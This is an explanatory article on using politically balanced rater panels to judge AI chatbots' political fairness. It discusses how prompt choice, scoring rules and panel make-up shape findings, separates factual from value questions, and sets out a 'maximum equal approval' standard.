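# Politically Balanced Panels for Evaluating AI: Their Effect on Findings and on Public Trust

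## What a balanced panel is meant to do

A politically balanced panel is a group of raters or experts in which opposing political sides have equal numbers or equal weight. Such a panel can judge whether a chatbot such as ChatGPT answers political questions, such as those about abortion or immigration, in a way that people on both sides would call fair. Few Americans use AI to understand politics directly, but nearly half use it for news at least occasionally, according to a survey cited in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026, The Washington Post). Since July 2025, the White House has also required "ideologically neutral" AI from federal contractors.

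Judging fairness is harder than it sounds. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes how researchers asked several AI models whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it, because doing so "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime, and readers on the whole saw it as left-leaning.

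Two people can understand an AI's answer about the death penalty correctly and still disagree about whether it is fair. An opponent of the death penalty might find the reasoning humane and mark the answer fair, while a supporter might notice that it doesn't mention the victims' families and mark it biased.

People do not always accept an answer that gives both sides equal space. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people rate AI answers with one paragraph for each side. One participant liked such an answer on taxing the wealthy because it "did not favor either viewpoint". Another rejected a similar answer on school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin". Media researchers describe a related pattern, the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against their own side.

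The Alibaba answer might well pass with a panel drawn only from opponents of the death penalty and fail with one drawn only from supporters. A balanced panel is supposed to stop either side from deciding the result alone. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) describes the aim as having as many people as possible on each side say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage of each side approving.

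### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation is a planned test of an AI model's behavior that produces a score or a finding. Someone chooses the prompts, which are the questions or instructions given to the model. Human raters or an AI grader (a model that scores AI output) then judge the model's answers. A scoring rule turns the judgments into numbers, and someone publishes a finding.

Stray and colleagues did this on a large scale. They picked 20 policy issues that divide Americans and searched poll archives for one question per issue that captured the main disagreement, such as "Should abortion be legal?" They then collected ten prompts per issue, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for the policy to strongly against it, so that the models would face loaded questions, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?", as well as calm ones. Five AI models answered every prompt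 in their default manner. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also wrote three more answers to each prompt: one arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and one presenting both sides, which brought the total to 1,600 answers.

The raters were 7,434 Americans. Each stated a position on an issue, read one answer without knowing which model had written it, and rated their agreement on a five-point scale with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted these ratings to a 0-to-1 scale and averaged them separately for the liberal and conservative sides of each issue. GPT's default answers scored 0.72 with the liberal side and 0.60 with the conservative side. Its two-sided answers scored 0.69 and 0.68.

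Newspapers run smaller tests. For Schaul's article, the Post took its questions from an academic study in which some 10,000 Americans had rated AI answers for slant. It told each model to answer in no more than 30 words, and one reporter sorted the answers by hand, by whether they contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. As a check, the Post put each question to each model five times and had an AI model sort those answers. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98 percent of cases. The Post's main finding was that 80 percent of the answers from the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments. OpenAI replied that it could not replicate the result, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products.

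### Where the evaluators' politics can enter

The choice of prompts can decide the result before any rater sees an answer. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, replicated the Post's test and changed the set-up one piece at a time. With the Post's instructions, GPT-5.5 again gave only left-leaning arguments in roughly 80 percent of answers. The share fell to 62 percent without the 30-word limit, and to 34 percent without any of the Post's instructions on style. Removing questions about fringe positions then lowered it to 15.8 percent. The remaining questions were those where at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

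Only the last of these changes involved a political judgment. One of the Post's questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources, with "yes" counting as the right-leaning answer. The replication's author argues that most Republicans would disagree with that answer. A Republican on the panel might have made the same objection, but only if the panel had a say in the questions before the rating stage. Most of the fall, from 80 to 34 percent, came from instructions with no political content, which balancing the raters would not correct.

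The wording of the scale also affects the findings. Stray and colleagues compared answers that took the reader's side with answers that presented both sides. Approval was lower for the two-sided answers, by a little under 10 percent on average, but agreement with "This AI response is fair" was at most 2 percent lower. An evaluator will therefore find a modest drop for balanced answers when asking about approval and almost no drop when asking about fairness.

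Judgments of slant can also vary with the grader's politics. In the study that Harrison describes, Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-leaning slant in most models, but Republicans saw a stronger one. AI graders have leanings too. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), AI models classifying news articles often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content and only 2 percent of far-right content.

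Researchers can still choose how to score the answers after collecting them. The LessWrong replication used two AI models to rescore the outputs under a stricter rule, which counted any preference for left-leaning arguments, even if the answer also gave the other side. Under that rule, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left. A critic of OpenAI could quote this figure, while a defender could quote the 15.8 percent from the same post.

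Bias can also enter at the last stage, reporting, because whoever writes the headline chooses the denominator. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* puts the share of ChatGPT responses with any sign of political bias below 0.01 percent, while the Post's figure is 80 percent. The two are hard to compare because OpenAI's figure is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code, whereas the Post counted only answers to political questions.

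### Two questions to keep apart

Changing who sits on a panel might change what the evaluation finds, who believes the result, or both. A change in findings that comes from changing only the evaluators is a composition effect. Who believes the result depends partly on perceived legitimacy, which is how far people accept an evaluator's right to decide, even when they dislike the decision.

A balanced panel can change an evaluation's findings without raising public trust, or raise trust without changing the findings. To illustrate the second possibility, suppose a university tests a chatbot on 100 questions about immigration and has two panels of ten judge the same answers by the same rules. One panel has ten Democrats, and the other has five Democrats and five Republicans. Both mark 30 answers as unfair, so the panel's composition makes no difference to the finding. Yet 20 percent of Republican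 voters accept the result when told it came from the all-Democratic panel, and 55 percent accept it when told it came from the balanced one.

Suppose instead that the all-Democratic panel marks 15 answers as unfair, the mixed panel marks 40, and the university never says who was on either panel. If half the public accepts the result in both cases, the panel's composition has changed the finding considerably without changing public acceptance.

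Good evidence shows that raters' backgrounds can change their verdicts, though some of it comes from related subjects. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and the UK talk with pairs of AI models and choose the better one. Among 28 models, a model's rank in a given age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Because participants picked their own topics and judged only which model they preferred, the result does not show how far Democrats and Republicans would differ over political fairness. But it does suggest that a panel with perfect party balance could still give misleading results if its members were too young.

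Averages can also hide much sharper splits on single items. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) gives an example from outside AI, in which people rated how offensive a statement would be as a Reddit comment. Raters under 30 gave the remark "Women's studies is dumb though, stop defending your degree?" a 5, while most raters aged 50 and over gave it a 1.

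Comparing published evaluations is a poor way to find a composition effect. For example, American raters judged Grok, which Elon Musk promotes as "anti-woke", the most left-leaning of the major models in a 2025 survey that the political economist Andrew Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*. The reporter for Schaul's article found more right-leaning answers from Grok than from any other model, though left-leaning ones were still more common. In the study by Stray and colleagues, Grok's default answers won almost equal approval from the two sides. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that researchers in Sweden found Grok to be the only model that deviated markedly from the political middle, on migration, crime and gender. The four tests differed not only in their evaluators but also in their prompts and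 scoring, and in one case the country, so their results can't show how much the evaluators contributed.

AI companies have used their own models to grade their products for political bias. Hall doubts that such graders match public perceptions, but argues that even if they did, self-grading "fails the legitimacy test" because the public is unlikely to trust a company's ratings of its own product. The argument is plausible, but Hall's essay offers no experiment to support it.

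### Kinds of evaluating group

A balanced panel is one choice among several, and each has supporters who expect something different from it.

| Group | Who judges | What supporters expect |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced lay panel | Ordinary people, with equal numbers or equal weight for opposing sides | Neither side can outvote the other. |
| Representative panel | Ordinary people whose make-up matches the population's | The finding will match what the public as a whole would say. |
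| Neutral experts | Specialists with no declared side | Knowledge and professional norms will keep politics out of the verdict. |
| Opposing experts | Specialists who expect opposite results | Each will catch the mistakes that favour the other. |
| Stakeholder panel | People who speak for the interests that an AI model affects, such as teachers or election officials | The panel will notice harms that party labels miss. |
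| AI grader | An AI model | It will apply one rule to thousands of answers at low cost. |

People often confuse balanced panels with representative ones. If 60 percent of a population favours the death penalty and 40 percent opposes it, a representative panel of 100 has 60 supporters and 40 opponents, while a balanced one has 50 of each. The balanced panel deliberately gives the smaller side more than its share. This makes sense for finding an answer both sides can accept, but much less sense for estimating what the public thinks, which is the purpose of a representative panel.

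One objection in principle to the idea of neutral experts is that an expert with no party may still hold a political position. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since the moderate views between left and right are a political position too. They conclude that neutrality comes in degrees, not that it is worthless. An expert can fall short of perfect neutrality and still be fairer than a partisan.

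### Perceived slant

Much of the evidence on AI and politics concerns perceived slant, which researchers measure by asking readers what political lean they see in an answer. For the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Americans compared anonymised answers from different AI models head to head and judged their partisan slant.

Researchers can instead compute a model's political lean without asking readers. The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, lists four ways: comparing the model's wording with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress, examining its policy recommendations, measuring the sentiment of its remarks about political figures, and giving it political questionnaires.

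Word counts rely on differences in the parties' vocabulary, such as one party saying "death tax" where the other says "estate tax". *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) weighted words and phrases by which party favoured them in congressional speeches from 2021, then used the weights to place Reddit comments on a scale from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). The method is fast and anyone can repeat it, but it doesn't capture the argument a text makes. Legislators who oppose abortion also speak of the value of human life, so a word count could put the Alibaba answer on the right, although readers put it on the left. A word count also can't detect that the answer left out the victims' families.

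Questionnaires have a different weakness, which is that a model's replies can shift with details that have nothing to do with politics. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models with many variations of the prompts. It found that the Political Compass, a set of statements to agree or disagree with, exaggerated the bias of some models, and that measures of bias were often unstable. An earlier paper had found a liberal bias in ChatGPT by asking it for its own views and those of the average Democrat and the average Republican. But according to *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, reversing the order of the two parties made ChatGPT's "opinions" agree with Republicans most of the time.

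Computing a political lean also requires someone to choose a zero point. Researchers in the Chalmers University of Technology project classified about 148,000 AI-written texts on 107 issues and compared them with the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties. By that comparison, GPT was mostly neutral. The Post counted single-payer health care as a left-leaning position for GPT to take, but it doesn't indicate a left lean in countries where conservatives also support it.

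Perceived slant avoids some of these problems because it measures the reaction that matters for trust, but it shares others. Readers set the zero point, and the hostile media effect can shift it, so the make-up of the panel matters much more for perceived slant than for a word count. A low slant score also does not guarantee a good answer. Stray and colleagues note that refusals show no slant, but a model that refuses to discuss the death penalty may still please nobody. Hall, whose research relies on readers' perceptions, conceded to Harrison that what users think is neutral may not always be factually correct.

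## Decide whether the question is one of fact or of values

An evaluator should sort the prompts into questions of fact and questions of values before recruiting a panel, because political balance serves a different purpose for each. If a chatbot says that unemployment rose last year, official statistics can show whether it did, and a panel that contradicts them is probably wrong, whatever its political make-up. If the chatbot says that the government should spend more on the unemployed, the evaluator has no comparable way to check the answer. Having equal numbers from each side then makes the panel's verdict fairer but can't make it more accurate.

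### Sorting a mixed question

Many political prompts contain both kinds of question. An evaluator can separate them in four steps:

1. Write out the separate claims that an answer to the prompt would have to make.
2. For each claim, ask whether two people who agreed on all the evidence could still disagree. If they could, the claim is about values. If not, it is factual.
3. For each factual claim, find out whether specialists working independently reach the same answer. If they do, treat the claim as settled, and otherwise as open.
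4. Check settled claims against the evidence, check whether the answer describes open claims as uncertain, and give the value claims to a balanced panel.

Whether the climate is warming is a factual question with a settled answer, even though political parties disagree about climate policy. Temperature records from land and sea show that the planet is more than 1°C warmer on average than it was in the late 19th century. A model that replies "scientists disagree" is wrong, even if half of a panel likes the reply.

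The question "Should the government tax carbon?" calls for a value judgment, but almost any answer will rest on factual claims, such as how much a tax would cut emissions and raise a family's fuel bills. The evaluator can compare those claims with published estimates. Whether the cut in emissions is worth the higher bills depends partly on how much weight a person gives to future generations. On that question, the balanced panel should judge whether the answer treats both sides' reasons fairly.

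"Does immigration raise crime?" is a factual question, but it is too vague to have a single answer. It could mean that immigrants commit more crimes per head than people born in the country, or that crime rises where immigrants settle. The evidence may also differ by country, type of crime and immigrants' legal status. The evaluator should therefore choose one version before the test, or check that the model's answer makes clear which version it addresses. Recommending a policy also involves values. Someone could accept that immigrants commit fewer crimes and still want less immigration, or accept that they commit more and still want to admit refugees.

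Sorting questions of fact from questions of values can remove a large share of the material. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) began with 796 articles from Facebook and dropped 299 because four research assistants found no claim of fact in the headline or opening lines. Untrained people may sort badly. The same paper cites a 2018 poll in which most Americans could not reliably tell factual statements from opinions. The sorters' politics could also affect where they draw the line, so an evaluator would do well to use trained sorters from both parties, publish the sorted list, and report results under both classifications for any prompt they disagree on.

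### How well balanced panels judge facts

The main experiments on balanced panels and factual accuracy concern news articles rather than AI. Allen and colleagues used 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged as possibly needing a fact-check. The 1,128 Americans they recruited online each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Half of the raters also saw the publisher's name. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles. The researchers then assembled politically balanced groups of different sizes from the lay ratings and compared each group's average with the professionals'.

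All three professionals gave the same verdict on only 49.3 percent of the articles. The correlation between their accuracy ratings averaged 0.62 (1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell in perfect step), and on political articles it averaged 0.56. A balanced group of eight laypeople who saw the publisher's name reached a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average, and a group of 22 reached 0.66.

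Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* that this comparison favored the laypeople. Allen and colleagues compared the lay groups with the average of three professionals, but compared each professional with only one other. An average contains less random error than a single person's ratings, so it is easier to match. Resnick and colleagues looked at a like-for-like comparison in the paper's appendix and found that fifty laypeople did slightly worse than one fact-checker.

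Allen and colleagues also tested whether a group's political makeup affected its accuracy. Groups of 26 Democrats agreed with the professionals significantly more than groups of 26 Republicans did, but not significantly more than balanced groups. Balance therefore did not detectably reduce accuracy, though it did not improve on the all-Democratic groups either.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, got worse results on a harder task. They collected 12,883 judgments of 135 popular stories from low-quality news sources within 72 hours of publication, often before any fact-checking organisation had checked them. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) reports from the same study that balanced groups matched the professionals' most common verdict less than 63 percent of the time, while a single professional matched it 72.8 percent of the time. Restricting the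 groups to people with high political knowledge raised the figure only to 64 percent. Resnick and colleagues point out that with 135 articles the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so chance could explain some of the gap. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using lay panels to check a chatbot's answers on breaking news.

### Looking up the evidence

Resnick and colleagues tested whether the gap between the two sides narrows when raters do their own research. They reused about 370 articles from the other two studies and divided the raters into three conditions. Some raters only read the article. Others also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. The rest reviewed links that the searchers had submitted, including the most popular link among liberals and the most popular among conservatives. In each condition, 18 liberals, 18 moderates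 and 18 conservatives rated every article.

Among raters who only read the article, the correlation between the average liberal and conservative ratings was 0.82. It was 0.88 among those who searched and 0.90 among those who reviewed other people's links. Searching raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.81 on political articles from the Facebook collection but made no difference on the articles from Godel and colleagues.

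Searching also brought laypeople closer to professional journalists. About 15 searchers could predict a journalist's rating as well as three other journalists could, whereas even 54 people who only read the articles could not match two journalists. Part of this advantage may be because the searchers who remained in the study were more diligent to begin with. Only 28 percent of the people assigned to search passed the qualifying stage, compared with 41 percent of those assigned just to read.

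An evaluator checking an AI model's factual claims should probably require raters to look for evidence too. The raters should not use the model under test to do this, since it could repeat its own mistake. They will also have more to check than the raters in these experiments did, because one chatbot answer can contain a dozen claims.

### Why equal numbers do not guarantee accuracy

Resnick and colleagues offer a simple model of how raters reach a judgment:

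judgment = truth + group offset + individual noise

The group offset is the error that people on one side share, whether it comes from bias or from lack of knowledge. The noise is error specific to one rater, caused by tiredness, for example. Adding more raters averages out the noise but not the offset.

A panel with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives produces the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, which is correct only when their errors are equal and opposite. Suppose an article deserves a 4 on a seven-point scale of how misleading it is. If liberals give it a 5 on average and conservatives a 3, the panel's average is 4, which is correct. If liberals give it a 4 and conservatives a 2, the panel's average is 3, and the liberals alone would have been more accurate.

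It is hard to tell from ratings alone which of these cases applies. In the experiment, four liberal searchers predicted a journalist's ratings about as well as two journalists did, but 18 conservative searchers could not. Resnick and colleagues say their data can't show whether the conservatives made more mistakes or the journalists shared the liberals' leanings. An evaluator who treats journalists' ratings as the correct answers therefore risks building the journalists' politics into the score, and should instead use primary records, such as court rulings or official counts, wherever they exist.

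Raters' politics do not always affect their factual judgments. An experiment in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found no evidence that raters' party affiliation affected their errors when they judged whether political statements were true. Some of the parties behind the statements were unfamiliar to the raters, so they may have had little reason to take sides.

Political mixing can also improve accuracy if panel members see one another's judgments. *Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-check Politicians* reports two experiments, with 180 and 240 participants, in which people judged 20 political statements, saw how others had judged them, and could then revise their answers. Only participants who saw the judgments of a politically mixed group became more accurate than a control group. This is a better argument for balance on factual questions than the argument from averaging, although the experiments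 were small.

### Partisans mostly challenge the other side

The news experiments assigned articles to raters. Volunteers who choose what to check behave differently, as Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand found in a study of Birdwatch, which let Twitter users flag misleading tweets and write notes correcting them. According to MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022), Democrats in the programme were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's tweet as a Republican's. Both groups also preferred notes from their own side. Democrats rated 83.1 percent of fellow Democrats' notes as helpful but only 43.3 percent of Republicans' notes, while Republicans rated 87.1 percent of fellow Republicans' notes as helpful but only 25.9 percent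 of Democrats' notes.

Volunteers who check only their opponents may still be right about them. For 86 percent of the 57 flagged tweets that professional fact-checkers reviewed, at least one fact-checker agreed that the tweet was misleading. Requiring only one to agree is a lenient test, but a larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024) showed 80 headlines to 2,380 Americans and asked them to flag the false ones. The more politically motivated half, measured by hostility to the other party, strength of views and political knowledge, flagged about twice as many headlines as the other half. They were more biased against the other side but also more accurate, with 77 percent of their flags on false headlines, compared with 61.5 percent for the less motivated half.

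In Birdwatch data from the first half of 2021, Martel and colleagues found that 67.1 percent of flags were on misleading tweets that favoured the other side, and 16.2 percent were on accurate tweets that favoured the other side. Users with more extreme politics flagged more tweets but were not detectably more or less accurate.

These findings suggest that a fact-checking panel should include committed partisans from more than one party. Volunteers from a single party might be right about most of what they challenge but overlook errors that help their own side. Evaluators of AI models can avoid much of this problem by assigning answers to raters at random. The problem returns when people choose what to check, such as when they write the test prompts or report bad answers through a chatbot's feedback button.

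### The false-balance objection

Giving opposing sides equal seats can make a settled fact look disputed. Suppose five members of a ten-person panel reject the evidence that the climate is warming. An answer that states the evidence plainly would get five approvals, while one that says "experts are divided" might get eight. A company that trained its model to win this panel's approval would teach it to give the false answer.

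Broadcasters faced a similar problem under the Fairness Doctrine, which required US stations to present contrasting views on controversial issues from 1949 to 1987. Hall recounts in *AI's Political Architecture* that critics blamed it for leading networks to avoid such issues, for fear of having to give airtime to everyone with an opinion. Neutrality of this kind also risks giving fringe views equal time. Hall's example from AI dates from February 2024, when Google's Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more and replied that this was for each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed the answer.

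A fair process can find more fault on one side than the other. Community Notes (formerly Birdwatch) publishes a note only when users who tend to disagree rate it helpful. Even so, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that the programme flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, and that Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on the platform. *Request a Note* (2025) likewise found that, among posts for which users had requested a note, those by Republicans were more likely to receive one. Renault and colleagues conclude that political bias cannot explain the difference they found. But users choose which posts to write notes on, and in the Birdwatch pilot Democrats chose more one-sidedly than Republicans did, so selection could account for part of the difference. In any case,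 an evaluator should not expect a model's factual errors to favour each party equally often, or adjust the scores until they do.

The usual reply to the false-balance objection is to score facts and values separately. An answer about a carbon tax would get one score for the accuracy of its claims about emissions and fuel bills, and another from a balanced panel for how fairly it treated each side's reasons. The evaluator would publish both scores without averaging them, so that the panel's approval could not make up for a false claim. Hall favours tests that cover factual accuracy, honesty about uncertainty and the ability to distinguish empirical claims from value judgments.

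Someone must still decide which facts are settled, a task Hall calls "enormously difficult". Hall wants AI companies to publish how their models decide this, and doesn't want a single group of experts to decide it for all of them. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that political balance made lay juries seem more legitimate, so including both parties among the fact-checkers may help the public accept their verdicts. The fact-checkers should have to cite evidence for their verdicts, so that a factual claim doesn't fail merely because half of them dislike it.

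Separate scores can also miss answers that mislead without containing a false statement. A chatbot asked about immigration and crime might quote five correct statistics, all chosen to support one side, and still pass a fact-check. A balanced panel is more likely to notice what is missing, so it should see the factual answers as well and be told to look for relevant evidence that the model left out.

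## Choose which political division to balance

After choosing which questions to give a balanced panel, an evaluator has to decide what to balance. A panel could have equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, of self-described liberals and conservatives, or of people on each side of the issue. The choice matters because many people disagree with their party about something.

On the death penalty, for example, Republicans mostly agree with one another and Democrats do not. In July 2026, 84 percent of Republicans favoured it for people convicted of murder and 15 percent opposed it, while Democrats split 51 to 48, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (2026). Both groups include independents who lean toward the party. Conservative Republicans favoured it by 87 to 12 percent, and liberal Democrats opposed it by 62 to 38. If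 a panel of 200 people matched these figures, its make-up would depend heavily on the method of balancing:

| Members of the panel | Favour the death penalty | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats | 135 | 63 |
| 100 conservative Republicans and 100 liberal Democrats | 125 | 74 |
| 100 supporters and 100 opponents | 100 | 100 |

A panel with perfect party balance would have more than twice as many supporters as opponents, and balancing by ideology would help only a little.

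Polls also don't reliably predict what a party's members on a panel will think. *Facts About the Death Penalty* (Anderson, 2025) cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 81 percent of Republicans and 32 percent of Democrats favoured the death penalty. With those figures, the party-balanced panel would have 113 supporters instead of 135. Part of the difference may come from how pollsters reach people. When Pew ran telephone and online surveys at about the same time in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points lower by telephone. An evaluator can instead ask each rater for their position on the issue.

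### One survey question for each issue

Stray and colleagues took this approach in the study described earlier, whose dataset they call PARETO. They recruited participants by ideology (45 percent conservative, 15 percent moderate and 40 percent liberal) but, when analysing the ratings, grouped them by their position on each issue, based on one survey question per issue. On abortion, one side said it should be legal in all or most cases, and the other said it should be illegal in all or most cases. The same person could therefore be on the conservative side of one issue and the liberal side of another.

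Each participant took a position on four issues and rated one AI answer on each issue using seven statements, for a total of 208,152 ratings. Five statements were about the answer, and two were about whether the participant would trust the AI and use it again. The researchers averaged each side's ratings separately, so the sides had equal weight even when one had more participants.

The method relies on choosing a good question. For gun control, the researchers found three common wordings in poll archives. One asked whether people favoured stricter gun laws, another contrasted gun rights with controlling gun violence, and a third contrasted the right to own guns with controlling gun ownership. The researchers preferred the third because it offered the clearest choice and pollsters had used it most often, in 39 surveys between 1993 and 2024. Their own version asked whether the government should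 "impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second Amendment rights".

Two questions about the same issue can divide people differently. Gallup's *Record-High 47% Want Unions to Have More Influence* reports that in August 2026, 89 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans approved of labour unions, while 73 percent of Democrats and only 19 percent of Republicans wanted unions to have more influence. Stray and colleagues used the approval question, on which majorities of both parties agree. The influence question would have separated the parties much more sharply. An evaluator should therefore publish the question, explain the choice, and check whether the finding holds under another reasonable wording.

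### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues turn the aim described earlier, high and equal approval from both sides, into a standard that they call "maximum equal approval". An evaluator with several answers to the same prompt can apply it in four steps:

1. Ask the raters for their positions on the issue, and divide them into two sides.
2. For each answer, average each side's ratings separately on a scale from 0 to 1. These averages are the approval scores.
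3. Remove any answer that another answer beats, meaning that the other one scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other side. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier. Among them, no switch can please one side more without pleasing the other less.
4. From the frontier, choose the answer with the smallest gap between the two approval scores.

Suppose a chatbot could give four answers to the question "Should gun laws be stricter?", with these invented scores:

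| Answer | Supporters of stricter laws | Opponents | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Argues for stricter laws | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.45 |
| B. Favours stricter laws but mentions objections | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| C. Presents both sides | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| D. Declines to discuss the issue | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Answer D has no gap, but both sides prefer C, so D is not on the frontier. A, B and C are on it, because moving from A to B or from B to C raises approval among opponents and lowers it among supporters. C has the smallest gap of the three and is the maximum equal approval answer. Selecting only for equal scores would have given D, and selecting only for the highest average would have given B.

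Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' approval scores for an answer y, and let P be the frontier. The standard selects the y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|. An evaluator could instead use the ratio of the scores, or choose the answer whose lower score is highest. Stray and colleagues show that all three rules select the same point, where s₁ = s₂, if the frontier is continuous and each side likes some answers more than the other side does. With only a few answers to choose from, the rules can select different ones.

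Equality can also mean a much lower score for one side when there are few answers. If the frontier contained only two answers, one scoring 0.55 with one side and 0.56 with the other, and the second scoring 0.80 and 0.54, the standard would select the first. Yet the second would raise one side's score by 0.25 and lower the other's by only 0.02. Publishing both sides' scores, and not just the winner, lets readers see when this has happened.

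### What the ratings showed

The table shows the average score of each of the eight kinds of answer in PARETO across the 20 issues, and the number of issues on which each kind reached the frontier or was the most neutral.

| Kind of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on the frontier | Issues as most neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, two-sided | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
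| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |

The two-sided answer was the most neutral on 60 percent of the issues under all three rules for measuring imbalance. Giving both sides equal space did not guarantee this result, since one side might have distrusted AI more or thought its own arguments were poorly made. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech reached 0.70 with both.

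The two sides approved of Grok's default answers almost equally, but those answers fell short of the frontier on 19 of the 20 issues, because some other kind of answer did better with one side and no worse with the other. Approval was also nearly equal only on average. Grok's answers pleased the liberal side more on abortion and affirmative action, and the conservative side more on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

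Two-sided answers lowered approval much more on some issues than on others. On abortion, the conservative side's approval was 26 percent lower for the two-sided answer than for the one that argued its own case. On moving police funds to social services, the liberal side's approval was 14 percent lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to readers who objected to including the opposing view at all. If so, better wording may not recover much of the lost approval.

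These results are better evidence about two-sided writing than about which company has the most neutral model. The researchers asked only GPT to write two-sided answers, and gave it a fixed plan with equal space for each side. Claude or Gemini might have done as well with the same instructions. The researchers also asked for answers of about 150 words, turned off the models' extended reasoning and removed formatting, so scores could differ in ordinary conversations.

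Small differences on single issues also deserve caution. Participants gave 29,736 sets of ratings, or about 186 for each kind of answer on each issue, which would be 93 per side if the two sides were equal in size. That is enough to detect a large gap but not to distinguish two answers whose scores differ by one or two hundredths.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 in its non-reasoning form, and Llama Maverick. Newer models now exist, including Grok 4.3, so the scores are not a current ranking. The standard does not depend on the model, and the researchers have released their prompts and answers for others to reuse.

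### Issues that do not follow the party line

Stray and colleagues also tested how well a single liberal-conservative line described their participants. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's answers vary most. The main direction ran from liberal to conservative, but a second, unrelated direction accounted for almost as much variation. Positions on labour unions and the death penalty lay closer to this second direction. Most participants also took a mix of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues.

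The exact results should be treated with some caution because each participant stated a position on only four of the 20 issues, leaving most of the data blank. The liberal-conservative line was still useful, since participants who took a conservative position on any one issue were somewhat more likely to take conservative positions on the others. Party also matters on the death penalty, as the 33-point difference in Pew's survey shows, but knowing a person's party is not enough to tell which side they are on.

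An evaluator who compares parties can therefore miss most of a disagreement. Suppose supporters of the death penalty give an answer 0.80 on average, opponents give it 0.40, and party makes no further difference. The gap between the parties is then:

party gap = issue gap × difference between the parties' shares of supporters

In Pew's survey, about 85 percent of Republicans and 52 percent of Democrats who gave an answer supported the death penalty. The party gap would be 0.40 × 0.33, or about 0.13. The evaluator would report that Republicans liked the answer somewhat more than Democrats did, but would miss that opponents of the death penalty had rejected it.

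The result is similar for labour unions. In the full tables for its August poll, Gallup (2026) reports that 5 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans disapprove of unions. A panel of 100 people from each party would have 141 who approve of unions and 48 who disapprove, and an issue gap of 0.40 would shrink to a party gap of 0.16. The parties' views can also change quickly. Republican approval of unions rose from 41 percent in 2025 to 52 percent a year later, according to Gallup. Two party-balanced panels recruited a year apart could therefore reach different verdicts on the same answer, even if nobody had changed their idea of fairness.

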